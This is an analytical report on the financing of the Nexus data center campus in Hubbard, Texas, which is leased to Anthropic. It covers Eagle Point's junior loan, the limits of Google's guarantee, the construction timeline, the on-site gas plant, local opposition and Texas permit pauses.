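The fund still has money in Nexus through the new loan and equity positions that followed the July refinancing. Its managers' comments to investors don't make clear how much it put into them or on what terms. They said the fund made $62 million of new investments during the quarter, with an average expected yield of 19.6%. The new Nexus loan may be part of that total, but its interest rate can't be inferred from the average, which could also include riskier investments such as CLO equity.

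The equity positions don't make the loan any safer, because shares in the project would lose their value before the loan did.

The fund is also in a poor position to absorb a loss. Its debt and preferred shares, which rank ahead of the ordinary shares, came to 49% of its assets at the end of September, above its target range of 27.5% to 37.5%. At that level, losing an investment worth 5% of the assets would reduce ordinary shareholders' net assets by about 10%. Net assets per share had already fallen 8% in the third quarter, to $4.17, and the managers estimated that they fell about another 9% in October.

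A fund like this has to keep its assets at at least twice the value of its debt and preferred shares. At the end of September the ratio was only about 204%, and October's losses would probably have taken it below 200% if the fund did nothing. The fund announced it would redeem some of its notes and preferred shares, and Majewski said it had slowed new investments partly because it needed cash for the redemptions. If Hubbard ran over budget and the junior lenders had to put in more money, this fund might struggle to pay its share.

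Eagle Point Income Company may also have invested in Nexus. Its managers didn't name Nexus on their August call, but portfolio manager Daniel Ko said that many of the fund's investments outside CLOs were the same as Eagle Point Credit Company's, in somewhat smaller concentrations (Eagle Point Income Company, *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Based on the fund's figures, all its investments outside CLOs appear to have totaled roughly $75 million at the end of June, so any Nexus position must have been a fraction of that.

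The two listed funds are too small to have supplied much of the $1.3 billion. Even if Eagle Point Credit Company had put the full $94 million back into the junior loan, it would hold only about 7% of that loan. Most of the rest must come from Eagle Point's other funds and accounts and from the outside lenders.

The two earlier loans were funded in a similar way. Eagle Point Credit Company supplied $72 million of a total of at least $200 million, or at most 36%. Most of the other $128 million or more probably came from Eagle Point's other clients.

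### A developer without a finished campus

Nexus's short history makes it hard to judge as a borrower. In March it said its founders had a combined construction record of more than $180 billion, up from $155 billion in December. They can't have built $25 billion of projects in three months, so Nexus probably hired more people or changed how it counts. A total like this can include any project that someone on the team worked on, even as one of many managers. Lenders can't tell from it how well these people build together or whether their past projects stayed on budget.

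The assets Nexus had assembled at Hubbard are better evidence. By March it had the land, the permits for the campus, access to natural gas and control of a supply of gas engines. According to Octus, Nexus also promises on its website that its campuses will include fiber-optic connections and a water supply. Anthropic then chose the site, and banks were willing to discuss lending $15 billion against it.

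Transition Equity Partners, the private equity firm behind Nexus, would take losses on its investment before the junior lenders took losses on their loan. It could also add more money if construction costs rose, but it hasn't publicly promised to, and without a promise the lenders couldn't normally make it pay.

### Was it a reasonable loan to make?

Eagle Point's argument for lending is mostly about how soon the site can have power. Powers said in March that Hubbard was one of the few American data center campuses that could have large amounts of power soon. Her colleague Nate Morse, head of strategic credit, pointed to Nexus's control of scarce gas engines and expected the site to have power within 12 months, or by about March 2027. If computing companies are short of power, the owner of a site that can open early should be able to find a tenant easily and charge a good rent. Anthropic's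 decision to lease the campus supports this argument.

But Nexus has already gained much of the benefit of early power, because the prospect of it helped the company win a tenant and raise money, which is how Eagle Point's first loans paid off. The junior lenders now need Nexus to deliver that power on time. Owning the engines removes one common cause of delay, but Nexus still has to install them and build everything around them.

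Eagle Point also knows the project unusually well. It had worked with Nexus for almost a year before the junior loan closed, and Van der Walt called it a partner "at every stage of the project". The Next Web says Wall Street's largest asset managers usually provide loans of this size, and Eagle Point's familiarity with the project may explain how a mid-sized firm came to lead this one. Larger firms would have had to study the campus from the beginning, while Eagle Point could move quickly. Bigger lenders may instead have looked at the loan and wanted a higher interest rate, but there is no public evidence for either explanation.

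Eagle Point's earlier loans also gave it a reason to want the deal to happen. Those loans needed a refinancing to be repaid quickly, and if Nexus had failed to complete its funding, Eagle Point could have been left with a claim on some land and equipment in Hill County. A lender in that position may be too generous with the next loan. The other investors in the junior loan are a partial check on this, if they had no earlier loans of their own to protect.

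The inexperience of both companies is a harder concern to dismiss. The project can hire experienced builders and engineers, and the banks have presumably done their own checks. But the banks have a guarantee from Google, and the $1.3 billion of junior debt would absorb losses before they do, so they could reasonably accept construction risks that should worry Eagle Point.

A small share of the loan could make sense for a large institution if the interest rate is high enough. A big position is harder to justify for a heavily indebted fund that ordinary investors can buy. Eagle Point Credit Company's shareholders did well from the first Nexus deal, but a similar-sized stake in the junior loan would expose them to much larger losses if the project failed.

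## What does Google guarantee, and does it protect the junior lenders?

Google's guarantee covers billions of dollars of Anthropic's rent and power payments, and it probably protects the banks well once the buildings are finished. The junior lenders get less from it, and possibly no cash, because Google limited its support to the minimum lenders required to complete the financing, according to the *Journal*'s July report, as cited by CNA.

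Google's guarantee covers four data center leases and the contracts under which Anthropic will buy electricity from the plant on the site. The power contracts matter because the loans also pay for the plant, which needs its own income. Google expects about 20% of the equity in return. Nobody has published the guarantee, so its amount, length and conditions are unknown.

### From lender to guarantor

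Google's reported role changed between March and July. In March the *Financial Times* reported that Google was likely to provide construction loans for a first phase costing more than $5 billion, while banks competed to arrange financing by midyear, according to Coinlive. On June 11 *The Information* reported that Anthropic's executives had discussed a different arrangement, in which Google would guarantee Anthropic's lease payments. Anthropic had by then signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements for American data centers, according to a Reuters summary carried by 93.5 The Lloyd, but the summary doesn't mention Hubbard.

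By the end of July, the plan for Hubbard was a Google guarantee and $15 billion from banks. The cost of the first phase had roughly tripled, probably because the project had grown rather than because each megawatt cost more. In March, the first phase was planned to have about 500 megawatts of capacity, at roughly $10 million per megawatt. The later $16 billion package includes a 1.6-gigawatt power plant, so it also comes to about $10 million per megawatt. The comparison is rough because a power plant's capacity isn't the same as that of the buildings it supplies.

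Google hasn't explained the change. One attraction of a guarantee is that it requires no cash unless the tenant defaults, whereas a construction loan requires billions of dollars at the start. Google's parent, Alphabet, was already spending more than its operations brought in.

### If Anthropic stops paying

Alphabet's quarterly reports describe its data center guarantees as a group, without describing the Hubbard contract. Alphabet (2026) reports that the guarantees have up to 15 years left and that its maximum exposure falls as the tenants make their payments.

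If Anthropic missed a payment at Hubbard, the project company would normally give it notice and time to pay. If Anthropic still didn't pay, the project company would demand the money from Google. Google's money would go into the lockbox account and be paid out in the same order as the rent. Banks usually insist on the right to demand payment from Google themselves, in case the developer fails to. The junior lenders, who lent to a different company, would normally have no such right.

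Google would have alternatives to making monthly payments. After a default, Alphabet has the right to take over the lease and use the building itself or sublet it to another company. It can also end the guarantee with a single termination payment, either under specific conditions or after a set period.

The junior lenders would do best if Google took over the leases. A company that takes over a lease normally owes the full rent, so a much stronger tenant would be paying the same amount. But Google isn't obliged to take them over. It would most want the buildings when computing was scarce, and Nexus could probably find another tenant then anyway. If nobody wanted the space, Google would have good reason to pay only what it had guaranteed.

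A termination payment could help the junior lenders or leave them with very little. 莊, summarizing a report by *The Information* in *Google表外擔保暴增至438億美元！豪賭AI、換取TPU銷售動能*, writes that Google may have to pay bondholders a large sum to end a guarantee early, but that the payment in effect becomes an ownership interest in the project.

Suppose the empty campus is worth $12 billion and Google pays off all $15 billion of senior debt. If Google takes no new shares in the project company, no debt ranks ahead of the junior loan and its lenders are repaid in full. If Google receives 95% of the project company in exchange for its payment, the holding company's remaining 5% is worth $600 million, less than half of what it owes the junior lenders.

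### Did Google guarantee the rent or the debt?

Bloomberg's source said Google was guaranteeing the senior debt, according to 金融界. But the *Journal* reported that Google was guaranteeing Anthropic's payments to its landlord.

Both descriptions could fit one contract. If the banks set the guaranteed rent just high enough to cover the interest and principal they are owed, and have the right to collect it, then Google is supporting the senior debt even though it has only promised to pay rent, and a banker might well call that guaranteeing the debt.

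The *Journal*'s version is more likely to be literally true, because it is more specific and matches the leases and payment obligations in Alphabet's description. The strongest evidence is a *Financial Times* report, relayed by Realtid's *Bankernas AI-larm*, that Google's support takes effect only when the data center is finished and that the bonds the banks hope to sell are likely to get a junk rating (below investment grade). A full guarantee of the debt would normally apply from the first dollar borrowed, and would give the bonds a rating close to Google's.

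The rating agency Fitch has given a junk rating to a project with Google's support before. Cipher, a former bitcoin miner, gave Google warrants, which are rights to buy shares, in a deal that included a guarantee. In November 2025 Fitch rated $1.4 billion of Cipher's data center notes BB-, three steps below investment grade, because of "elevated completion risk", according to Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining’s $1.4 billion secured notes at ‘BB-‘* (2025).

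The two kinds of guarantee would also have different effects after a default. A guarantor that pays a borrower's debt usually takes over the lender's claim on the borrower. If Google had guaranteed the senior debt and paid it, the project company could owe Google the $15 billion, which would still rank ahead of the junior loan. If Google pays Anthropic's rent, its claim for repayment is normally against Anthropic, not the project company.

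### How much rent would reach the junior lenders?

The table uses the imaginary month from earlier, with rent of $160 million, to show how much the level of the guarantee matters. It assumes that the campus is finished, Anthropic pays nothing and Google pays the guaranteed amount on time. It counts power payments as part of the rent. As before, running costs are $20 million, the banks are due $110 million and the reserves take $5 million.

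| Millions of dollars a month | Google pays | Banks receive | Left over | Goes up to the holding company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google guarantees all the rent | 160 | 110 | 25 | 25 |
| Google guarantees $150 million | 150 | 110 | 15 | 0 |
| Google guarantees $135 million | 135 | 110 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, enough money is left over to pay the junior loan's $13 million of interest, but it stays in the project company because the debt service coverage ratio is about 1.18, below the assumed minimum of 1.20. As before, the holding company receives nothing unless rent reaches about 95% of the full amount, while the banks are paid in full at about 81%.

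A guarantee between those two levels would therefore pay the banks in full and the junior lenders nothing. Google's guarantee probably falls in that range if the banks set the minimum, because they had no reason to insist on rent that would go only to other lenders. The junior lenders may have asked for more, since the financing needed their money too, but Eagle Point mentioned no support from Google when it announced the loan.

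Even full coverage might not protect the junior lenders, because senior lenders often block payments to the owners while a main tenant is in default, whatever the coverage ratio. The junior lenders would then have to wait for Nexus to find a new tenant or for Google to take over the leases.

How much of the junior loan a guarantee of "billions of dollars" would repay also depends on how long the guarantee lasts. Five years of full rent would cost Google at most $9.6 billion in this example. If the banks let the money through, the holding company would receive $25 million a month, enough at 12% interest to reduce the junior loan from $1.3 billion to about $320 million by the end of the five years. Spread over 15 years, the same $9.6 billion would come to about $53 million a month, which wouldn't cover even the banks' interest, so the junior lenders would get nothing from it.

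### What a minimum guarantee is still worth

A guarantee that pays only the banks would still help the junior lenders. As long as the banks receive their money, they have less reason to seize the campus, and the junior lenders keep their claim on the shares. That gives Nexus time to look for another tenant.

Google's payments would also reduce the debt ahead of the junior loan. In the example, three years of payments to the banks would cut the senior debt by about $1.1 billion, while the junior loan would grow by a little over $500 million if its interest went unpaid. The campus would then have to be worth about $15.7 billion to repay everyone, down from $16.3 billion at the start. The senior debt would shrink this way only if it has scheduled principal payments, which the bridge loan probably lacks.

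The guarantee also makes the junior lenders less likely to face this situation, because banks charge less interest when Google guarantees the rent. If the senior interest rate were one percentage point higher, the project company would pay another $150 million a year before any money reached the holding company. That is nearly as much as the junior loan's yearly interest of $156 million.

### What the guarantee may leave out

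The biggest gap is the construction period. Realtid points out that if Google's support starts only when the data center is finished, investors carry the risk of delays and cost overruns. The junior lenders would bear any resulting losses before the banks did.

Suppose Anthropic ran out of money in March 2027, with the first building still unfinished. Google might owe nothing yet. If the contract let the guarantee take effect later despite the earlier default, the banks would have a strong reason to pay to finish the building, because Google would start paying once it was complete. If the contract didn't allow this, the lenders would have a half-built campus with no tenant and no guarantor.

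"Finished" could also mean several things. The guarantee might start for each building as it opens, and so would cover only a quarter of the rent after the first of four equal buildings opened. Or it might start only when all four are ready, which would be much worse for the lenders.

Google's guarantee may not protect the lenders if the building is late either, because a promise to pay what a tenant owes normally covers nothing more. Tenants often have the right to cancel a lease if the landlord misses a deadline by too long. If Anthropic had that right and used it, it would owe no further rent and so wouldn't be in default. It also wouldn't be in default for paying less rent if the gas plant broke down and the lease allowed a reduction until the power came back.

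Google has accepted tougher terms elsewhere. Its guarantee for a data center built by Hut 8, another former bitcoin miner, covers all the tenant's payments over 15 years if the tenant defaults, and neither side can end the deal on its own because of a serious construction delay, according to Fitch, as cited by 莊. The lease is worth $7 billion, and Google received no warrants in the deal. People familiar with the deal called its terms unusual and unlikely to be repeated.

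The tenant at Hut 8's site is Fluidstack, which rents data centers and sells computing power to companies such as Anthropic. Epoch AI found that Google's support for five Fluidstack sites also takes effect only if Fluidstack fails to pay. At Hubbard, Anthropic signed the leases itself, so a default by Anthropic would trigger Google's promise directly.

### How much has Google promised altogether?

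The Hubbard guarantee is one of many. At June 30, 2026, Alphabet could have owed up to $43.8 billion under its signed data center guarantees, up from $16.9 billion six months earlier. By September 30 the maximum was $48.0 billion, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026).

The table also lists Alphabet's related promises. Their June figures come from Barchart's *Google Piles On Off-Balance-Sheet Risk to Fuel Its AI Chip Push*, and their September figures come from Sean and from El Espectador's *Alphabet alerta sobre riesgos de la IA mientras aumentan sus compromisos financieros*.

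| Maximum exposure, billions of dollars | June 30 | September 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed data center guarantees | 43.8 | 48.0 |
| Guarantees promised but not yet signed | 24.1 | 27.7 |
| Guarantees for power equipment and energy | 7.6 | 16.2 |
| Possible buybacks of AI chip systems | Not given | 6.6 |
| Total | 75.5 | 98.5 |

Alphabet doesn't name the developers or tenants, so Hubbard's share of the guarantees is unknown. A guarantee big enough to repay the banks by itself would be at least $15 billion, but the signed total rose by only $4.2 billion in the third quarter. Unless other guarantees shrank sharply that quarter, Google had signed a guarantee that large for Hubbard by the end of June, had not yet signed it at the end of September, or promised much less than $15 billion.

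The last possibility would be a problem for the banks as well as the junior lenders, because part of the senior debt would then depend on Anthropic or its replacement. The expected junk rating would fit either this possibility or a larger guarantee that starts only at completion, so it doesn't show which is true.

Alphabet expects to pay far less than the maximum. At June 30 it recorded a liability of $815 million for the signed guarantees, just under 2% of its maximum exposure. Alphabet's calculation takes account of both the likelihood that tenants default and its rights under the contracts, such as the right to use a building after the tenant fails. The liability could therefore be small even if a tenant were quite likely to default, as long as Google valued the building highly enough.

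### Too much risk in too few companies?

Guarantees like this one make each loan safer but tie many loans to the same few companies. A bank that lends to Nexus, Hut 8 and Cipher has three borrowers in three places, but it is less diversified than it looks if it relies on Google to make all three loans safe. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, argued that supplier guarantees may reduce the risk to individual lenders while concentrating it in the wider financial system, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*.

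The other guarantors also sell chips. Broadcom could owe as much as about $43 billion if Anthropic stopped paying for equipment under a deal announced in October, the same article reported. Nvidia has been in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of debt for a 460-megawatt data center that Anthropic plans to use, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project*. Nvidia has also discussed a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to Asianet Newsable's report on Hubbard.

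These companies would probably have to pay when their own finances were weaker. Google owns shares in Anthropic and has a cloud agreement with it worth $114.5 billion through 2033, according to Mint's *Alphabet swaps buybacks for data centers. Wall Street is getting nervous*. If Anthropic failed, Google could lose that revenue and the value of its shares just as landlords began asking it for rent. Finance specialists use the term wrong-way risk when a guarantor becomes weaker for the same reason that it has to pay.

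Google can afford to pay out on its guarantees. Alphabet generated about $185 billion in cash from operations in the 12 months to June, according to Barchart. If every tenant behind the $48.0 billion in guarantees defaulted at once, and the payments were spread evenly over 15 years, Google would owe about $3.2 billion a year, less than 2% of that cash. Some of the guarantees are shorter, so the early payments would be higher but still manageable.

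According to 莊, Jordan Chalfin of the research firm CreditSights said the maximum figure shouldn't alarm outsiders too much, because Google can usually take over a defaulting tenant's lease and gain scarce computing capacity. This argument is stronger for Google than for most guarantors, because Google is the company best placed to use the chips planned for Hubbard. They are TPUs, which Google designed, and Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA warned that they may be harder to rent to someone else than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers use them.

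Alphabet has less spare cash than its reputation suggests, though. In the third quarter, its investment spending exceeded the cash from its operations by $9.1 billion, the second quarterly shortfall in a row, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. It has been borrowing and selling shares to cover the gap. It has also signed $130.5 billion of leases for its own use that haven't started yet, as Sean reported. If demand for AI slumped, Google would have unused space in its own data centers to fill before it needed Anthropic's.

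For Hubbard, Google's ability to pay is a much smaller worry than the limits of its guarantee. Alphabet had $265.1 billion of cash and tradable securities at the end of September, according to El Espectador, or about $190 billion excluding SpaceX shares that it couldn't freely sell. The wider danger is that Google stops offering new guarantees long before it struggles to honor existing ones. Fitch's Anubhav Arora told *The Information* that investment-grade ratings for these data centers depend heavily on Google's support, so developers who still needed a guarantor could find it much harder to borrow.

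## What is being built at Hubbard, and what could delay it?

Nexus is building four data center buildings and a 1.6-gigawatt gas plant on rural land outside Hubbard. It has told the state it will finish the first building in October 2027 and the second in January 2028. A late opening would add interest to the loans and probably delay the start of Google's guarantee. Local opposition and a statewide halt to permits don't seem to have stopped the work, but it is unclear whether Nexus has every permit the power plant needs.

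### The site and the buildings

The campus lies between Highway 171 and County Road 3369. The Lakelander, a local newspaper, reported its size as about 2,000 acres in February, and Eagle Point reported about 2,900 acres a month later. KXXV's *Nexus Data Center withdraws tax break agreement* reports that County Judge Shane Brassell, who heads Hill County's government, said Nexus first told the county it had bought 400 acres and later said it had bought about 3,000. Much of the extra land is probably for later phases.

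The first four buildings will take up little of the 2,000-acre site. Nexus registered the first at 491,378 square feet, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026), and gave the same size for the second. If all four are that big, they will have about 45 acres of floor space, equal to roughly 2% of the site. The power plant, roads and rainwater ponds will take up more.

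The plans have grown quickly. In February, Nexus expected each building to have 400,000 square feet. The planned power supply grew much more, from 600 megawatts in December 2025, according to Data Center Map, to 1.6 gigawatts in July reports on the bank loan. By The Texas Tribune's rule of thumb, 1.6 gigawatts could supply more than 640,000 homes. In August, w.media still reported a capacity of up to 600 megawatts, probably from the older plan.

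### Power without the grid

A large new customer on the Texas grid has to wait while the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, studies whether the system can serve it. Utilities may then need to build lines and substations. Many Texas developers plan their own gas plants to avoid this wait, according to The Texas Tribune's *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas* (2025).

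Behind-the-meter power lets Nexus open a building as soon as its own generators can run it. In August Governor Greg Abbott paused approval of new grid connections for data centers during an audit, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. That pause doesn't affect a campus that needs no grid connection, but such a campus does need an air permit for its power plant. A data center on the grid would need an air permit only for its backup generators.

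The power plant at Hubbard also needs its own spare capacity, because it can't rely on the hundreds of other stations that can make up for a breakdown on the grid. Baxtel's *Nexus*, a page in a data center directory, lists turbines, engines and battery storage.

The size of each generator affects how much of the plant's capacity Nexus can use. To have enough power with one generator broken and another down for maintenance, it would have to hold back 40 megawatts if it used 20-megawatt engines, leaving 1,560 for the campus. With 300-megawatt turbines, it would have to hold back 600, leaving only 1,000. Small engines are therefore useful for an isolated site, although there are many more to install and maintain.

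Hubbard may have little spare capacity. Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, lists the second and fourth buildings at 400 megawatts each. Four such buildings running at full power would use the plant's entire output. But Cleanview may have calculated that figure by dividing the plant's capacity by four, and data centers rarely draw their full rated power.

Batteries can cover the gap between a generator's failure and the start of a spare one. They can't replace gas-fired power for long, so data centers often keep diesel generators too. Some sites have more than 150 megawatts of diesel capacity, according to the American College of Environmental Lawyers, but even that would supply less than a tenth of Hubbard's planned load. If the gas stopped flowing, as it did in parts of Texas during the February 2021 freeze, most of the computers would probably have to shut down unless Nexus had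 a second source of power.

A grid connection could be that source, but it isn't clear whether Nexus plans one. The Lakelander reported that Jeff Mashburn, who told county commissioners he had worked on data centers, asked in February whether the plant would connect to the grid and how a fault might affect the wider system. Nexus says its design "removes reliance on the grid", which doesn't rule out a connection for emergencies.

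### How a $400 million building fits into a $16 billion package

The August financing pays for the first phase, which is probably all four buildings and the whole 1.6-gigawatt plant. The evidence is that the bank loan covers a project with four Anthropic leases and a plant of that size, according to CNA's *Banks in talks to lend $15 billion for Anthropic data center*.

Nexus told the state that the first two buildings would cost an estimated $400 million each. At that price, four buildings would cost $1.6 billion, a tenth of the financing.

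The filed estimate probably covers little more than the building itself. Its stated scope is a "Data Center with site improvements". The state uses the registration to check whether disabled people will be able to use the building, so Nexus had no need to list the cost of its generators there. If each building uses 400 megawatts, the estimate comes to $1 million per megawatt, far too little for a data center including its electrical and cooling equipment.

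A rough budget shows where the rest could go. If the gas plant costs $2.5 million per megawatt, it would total $4 billion. Interest would add about $1 billion, assuming a 6.5% rate and that, on average, half of the banks' $15 billion is drawn over two years. The buildings add $1.6 billion, bringing the total to $6.6 billion. The remaining $9.7 billion of the $16.3 billion would have to pay for transformers, cooling equipment, fees, reserves and perhaps the earlier loans. That is about $6 million per megawatt, which is plausible even if it includes no chips.

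### When will it open?

| Building | Start | Completion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 6, 2026 | October 29, 2027 | State registration |
| 2 | June 30, 2026 | January 5, 2028 | State registration |
| 3 | Not given | Not given | |
| 4 | Not given | 2029 | Cleanview |

These dates are later than those reported in March, when the press expected about 500 megawatts by late 2026, roughly a year before the first building's completion date. Eagle Point expected the site to have power by about March 2027.

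The dates may differ partly because they refer to different milestones. Nexus could start some generators before it finishes a building, and a tenant can sometimes move into one hall while builders work on the next. But generators alone bring in little revenue, because Anthropic can't use much electricity until it has somewhere to put its computers. The completion dates are therefore the safer guide for the lenders.

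Those dates are only plans. Nexus registered the first building in June, five months after the start date on the form. It registered the second five days before work was due to begin, without naming a design firm, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. w.media reported that construction of the second building began in June, but the dates it gave match those in the registrations, so it may have mistaken the planned start for the actual one.

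The latest description of the site suggests that a lot of groundwork remained in the summer of 2026. In an undated notice online by September, BIC Magazine reported that the contractor Forgen was moving earth, grading and strengthening the soil, and building roads for heavy trucks. The work was meant to prepare the site for "accelerated vertical construction", generator yards and switchyards (which control and route the electricity).

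Site preparation had started in November 2025, so the groundwork lasted at least nine months. On a campus this large, Forgen could have been preparing land for later buildings while other crews worked on the first. But the notice makes the old target of 500 megawatts by late 2026 look unrealistic, and Nexus doesn't seem to have announced that any of the plant is running.

### Why the last building matters to the junior lenders

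Project finance lenders often block payments to the owners until the entire project is complete. If the Hubbard banks do this, the junior lenders might not receive any cash from rent until the fourth building is complete.

If the lenders added unpaid interest to the loan at the 12% rate assumed earlier, the junior debt would grow from $1.3 billion to about $1.7 billion by the start of 2029. If the fourth building opened at the end of that year instead, the debt would reach about $1.9 billion by then.

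The banks could tolerate that delay much better. In the imaginary month above, three open buildings would bring in $120 million of rent. After $15 million of running costs and $81 million of bank interest, $24 million would remain, which the banks could refuse to release. They would have trouble only if their loan also required large principal payments.

A delay to the first two buildings would be more serious for everyone, because the project would have little or no rent coming in to pay the banks.

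### What the neighbors object to

Many residents have told the county that they don't want the campus, mostly because of its water use, noise and pollution. About 250 people attended Nexus's town hall in November 2025. Nexus later said it was holding such meetings regularly, but Amy Teal, who lives in nearby Whitney, objected that nobody had been allowed to record the November meeting.

Teal pointed to the drought in Texas. Nexus answered that rain would be its main source of water and that studies showed it could capture 2 billion gallons a year. Nexus also has an agreement to take up to 100,000 gallons a day of treated wastewater from Hubbard, and the local groundwater district has approved a backup well.

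The rainwater figure looks optimistic. An inch of rain on 2,000 acres is about 54 million gallons, so collecting 2 billion gallons would take about 37 inches, roughly all the rain that falls there in an average year. Some of that rain would soak into the ground or evaporate. Nexus would need about 25 inches on 2,900 acres, which is still most of the year's rain. The wastewater would add less than 2% to the total. The campus may need far less than 2 billion gallons, but in a dry year it would depend more on the well, at a time when its neighbors would be most worried about their own wells.

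Nexus promised to keep noise at or below 65 decibels, which it compared to a normal conversation. How well that limit protects residents depends on where Nexus measures the noise. Sixty-five decibels at the edge of the site could be faint at a house two miles away, but would be hard to live with outside a bedroom window all night.

Residents also worried about asthma and heart disease. A Nexus representative replied that the federal government would closely regulate the plant's emissions. Regulation offers some protection, but a plant can meet its legal limits and still make the local air worse.

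Speakers at a May hearing were concerned about fires in areas with only volunteer fire departments. The commissioners also wanted time to study the effects on roads and drainage, and they supported hiring a county fire marshal to inspect new projects.

Nexus's main argument for the campus is economic. It expects about 2,500 construction jobs over several years, followed by permanent jobs, some of them open to local people without specialized skills. According to The Lakelander's account of the February hearing, Nexus did not say how many permanent jobs there would be. Data centers usually need far fewer people to run them than to build them, so the county's lasting benefit would probably come more from taxes than from wages.

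### Hill County's tax talks and building pause

On February 10, 2026, the county commissioners created a reinvestment zone for the campus, which the law required before they could offer Nexus a tax break. Nexus wanted to pay agreed amounts for ten years instead of ordinary county property tax. Nexus senior vice president Megan Claydon said the payments would be predictable for both sides and wouldn't be "a free ride".

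Teal argued that Nexus would build with or without a tax break, so the county had no reason to give one. She seems to have been right, since Nexus kept building after Brassell announced on April 7 that it had withdrawn its request. The Lakelander reported that Nexus gave the county no reason for withdrawing, though Brassell suggested that the county's negotiating tactics might have played a part.

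The withdrawal should raise the campus's tax bill, which the project company pays before it pays any lender, but the effect is probably small. If the county valued the campus at $10 billion, each tenth of a percentage point of tax would cost $10 million a year, or less than $1 million a month. In the imaginary good month, the company had $25 million left after paying the banks.

The residents may have lost more, because the county could have demanded limits on noise or water use in return for a tax break. Texas counties have little other power over what a company builds on its own land. Commissioner Jim Holcomb told KXXV he had hoped a deal would reduce the effects on nearby communities.

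The commissioners tested that power on May 12, when they voted to pause new data centers, power plants and large battery sites outside city limits for up to 12 months. Brassell broke a 2–2 tie after nearly four hours of public comments. County Attorney David Holmes warned that the county lacked the authority to impose the pause. He said even Texas cities, which have more power over building, can impose only two three-month pauses, according to The Lakelander.

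The order exempted existing projects, so Nexus could continue with its first building, but the later ones were less certain. The second was planned to start on June 30, and if the pause had still been in force then, opponents could have argued that it was a new project.

The pause ended with that question unresolved. RCM Hill, a developer with contracts to buy more than 800 acres elsewhere in the county, sued on May 27 for $100 million. In early June, about three weeks after the original vote, the commissioners unanimously repealed the pause and adopted a checklist for data center developers instead, according to Goldenstein. Brassell still called the pause a success because some developers had left the county.

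The dispute probably made Hubbard safer for its lenders in the short term, because it showed that the county couldn't easily stop a data center even when most of its commissioners wanted to try. The checklist could still slow later phases if it applies to them.

### The state stops issuing permits

On September 21, a month after Eagle Point announced the junior loan, Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing "all permits related to data center projects". The halt was to last until ERCOT finished reviewing information from developers that wanted to connect to the grid. It covered permits for power generation, water rights and wastewater, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Pauses All Environmental Permitting for Data Centers* (2026).

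The order didn't cancel existing permits, so Nexus could keep working under the ones it had. But it couldn't get a new air permit or expand an existing one while the halt lasted.

TCEQ applied the order unevenly at first. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the agency had approved at least six stormwater permits for data center construction after September 21. Builders need these permits before they clear and grade a large site. TCEQ then suspended the permits Public Citizen had found (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). La Nación reported that the agency also shut down its electronic filing system and made developers apply on paper.

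Nexus had been clearing and grading its land since the previous November, so it should have had a stormwater permit long before the halt. Nexus could have had a problem if it needed another permit for later buildings.

TCEQ resumed normal reviews in November, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished gathering information. ERCOT had received answers from 93% of 465 projects and planned to publish its findings on December 10. By then TCEQ had already given SpaceX an air permit for a $24 billion data center, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

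The halt lasted about two months, which could delay a project with a pending permit by at least that long, and possibly longer if applications piled up. The National Law Review advised companies to check what their contracts say about regulatory delays. If Anthropic's leases excuse Nexus for such a delay, Anthropic couldn't cancel them because of it.

### Does the power plant have its air permits?

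Public accounts conflict on whether the Hubbard power plant has all its permits. In February, Nexus representatives told the county that the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) had issued permits for the plant. In March, Nexus called Hubbard its "first fully permitted campus" in Eagle Point's announcement. Baxtel, however, says the state air permit is still pending. None of these accounts includes a permit number, type or date, so the conflict can't be resolved without TCEQ's own record.

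The air permit is the most important state approval for a private gas plant. Texas has no general process for approving where such plants are built, and TCEQ has no authority over noise and little over groundwater, according to the University of Houston Law Center's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede*.

Texas offers several kinds of air permit, some of them very quick to get. A developer can often install emergency diesel generators under a general rule, without individual public notice or a hearing. For smaller gas plants, it can register under a standard permit with conditions already set by the state environmental agency, TCEQ. The American College of Environmental Lawyers says registration takes weeks. Plants with high enough emissions need an individual permit under federal rules. The process usually takes much longer and gives the public more chance to object.

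One developer applied on December 23 to install 206 gas generators, totaling 519 megawatts, at a data center outside San Antonio. TCEQ granted the permit on January 14, The Texas Tribune reported. The Environmental Integrity Project's *A Pollution Footprint the Size of Texas* (2025) found that the state had authorized at least two gas plants within 48 hours, and questioned how careful the state's reviews had been.

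Nexus could therefore have received a permit by February even if it had applied only a few months earlier. But at that time it was planning a plant of about 600 megawatts, and a permit for that plant wouldn't normally cover one of 1.6 gigawatts. So Nexus may have one permit and be waiting for another, which would make both Nexus and Baxtel right.

The second permit could be harder to get. Federal law treats a site as a major source of hazardous pollution if it could emit 10 tons a year of any one such pollutant. The San Antonio generators may emit up to 10 tons of formaldehyde a year, and a 1.6-gigawatt plant using the same generators could emit about 31 tons. Nexus might stay below the threshold by using cleaner equipment or more turbines, which usually emit less formaldehyde than engines.

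The banks would normally check the permits before lending $15 billion, so Nexus probably has at least those it needs for the first buildings. The banks may have agreed to lend while a permit for the rest was pending, on the condition that Nexus couldn't draw all the money until that permit was granted.

### Could the next governor stop it?

Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to pause new data center approvals until the legislature passes stricter rules. She takes office on January 19, 2027, according to The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms*. The legislature convenes in January, and its regular sessions last up to 140 days, so her pause could last until June or later.

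She may find it harder than Abbott did to get TCEQ to cooperate. The governor appoints the agency's three commissioners to six-year terms, so she would start with Abbott's appointees.

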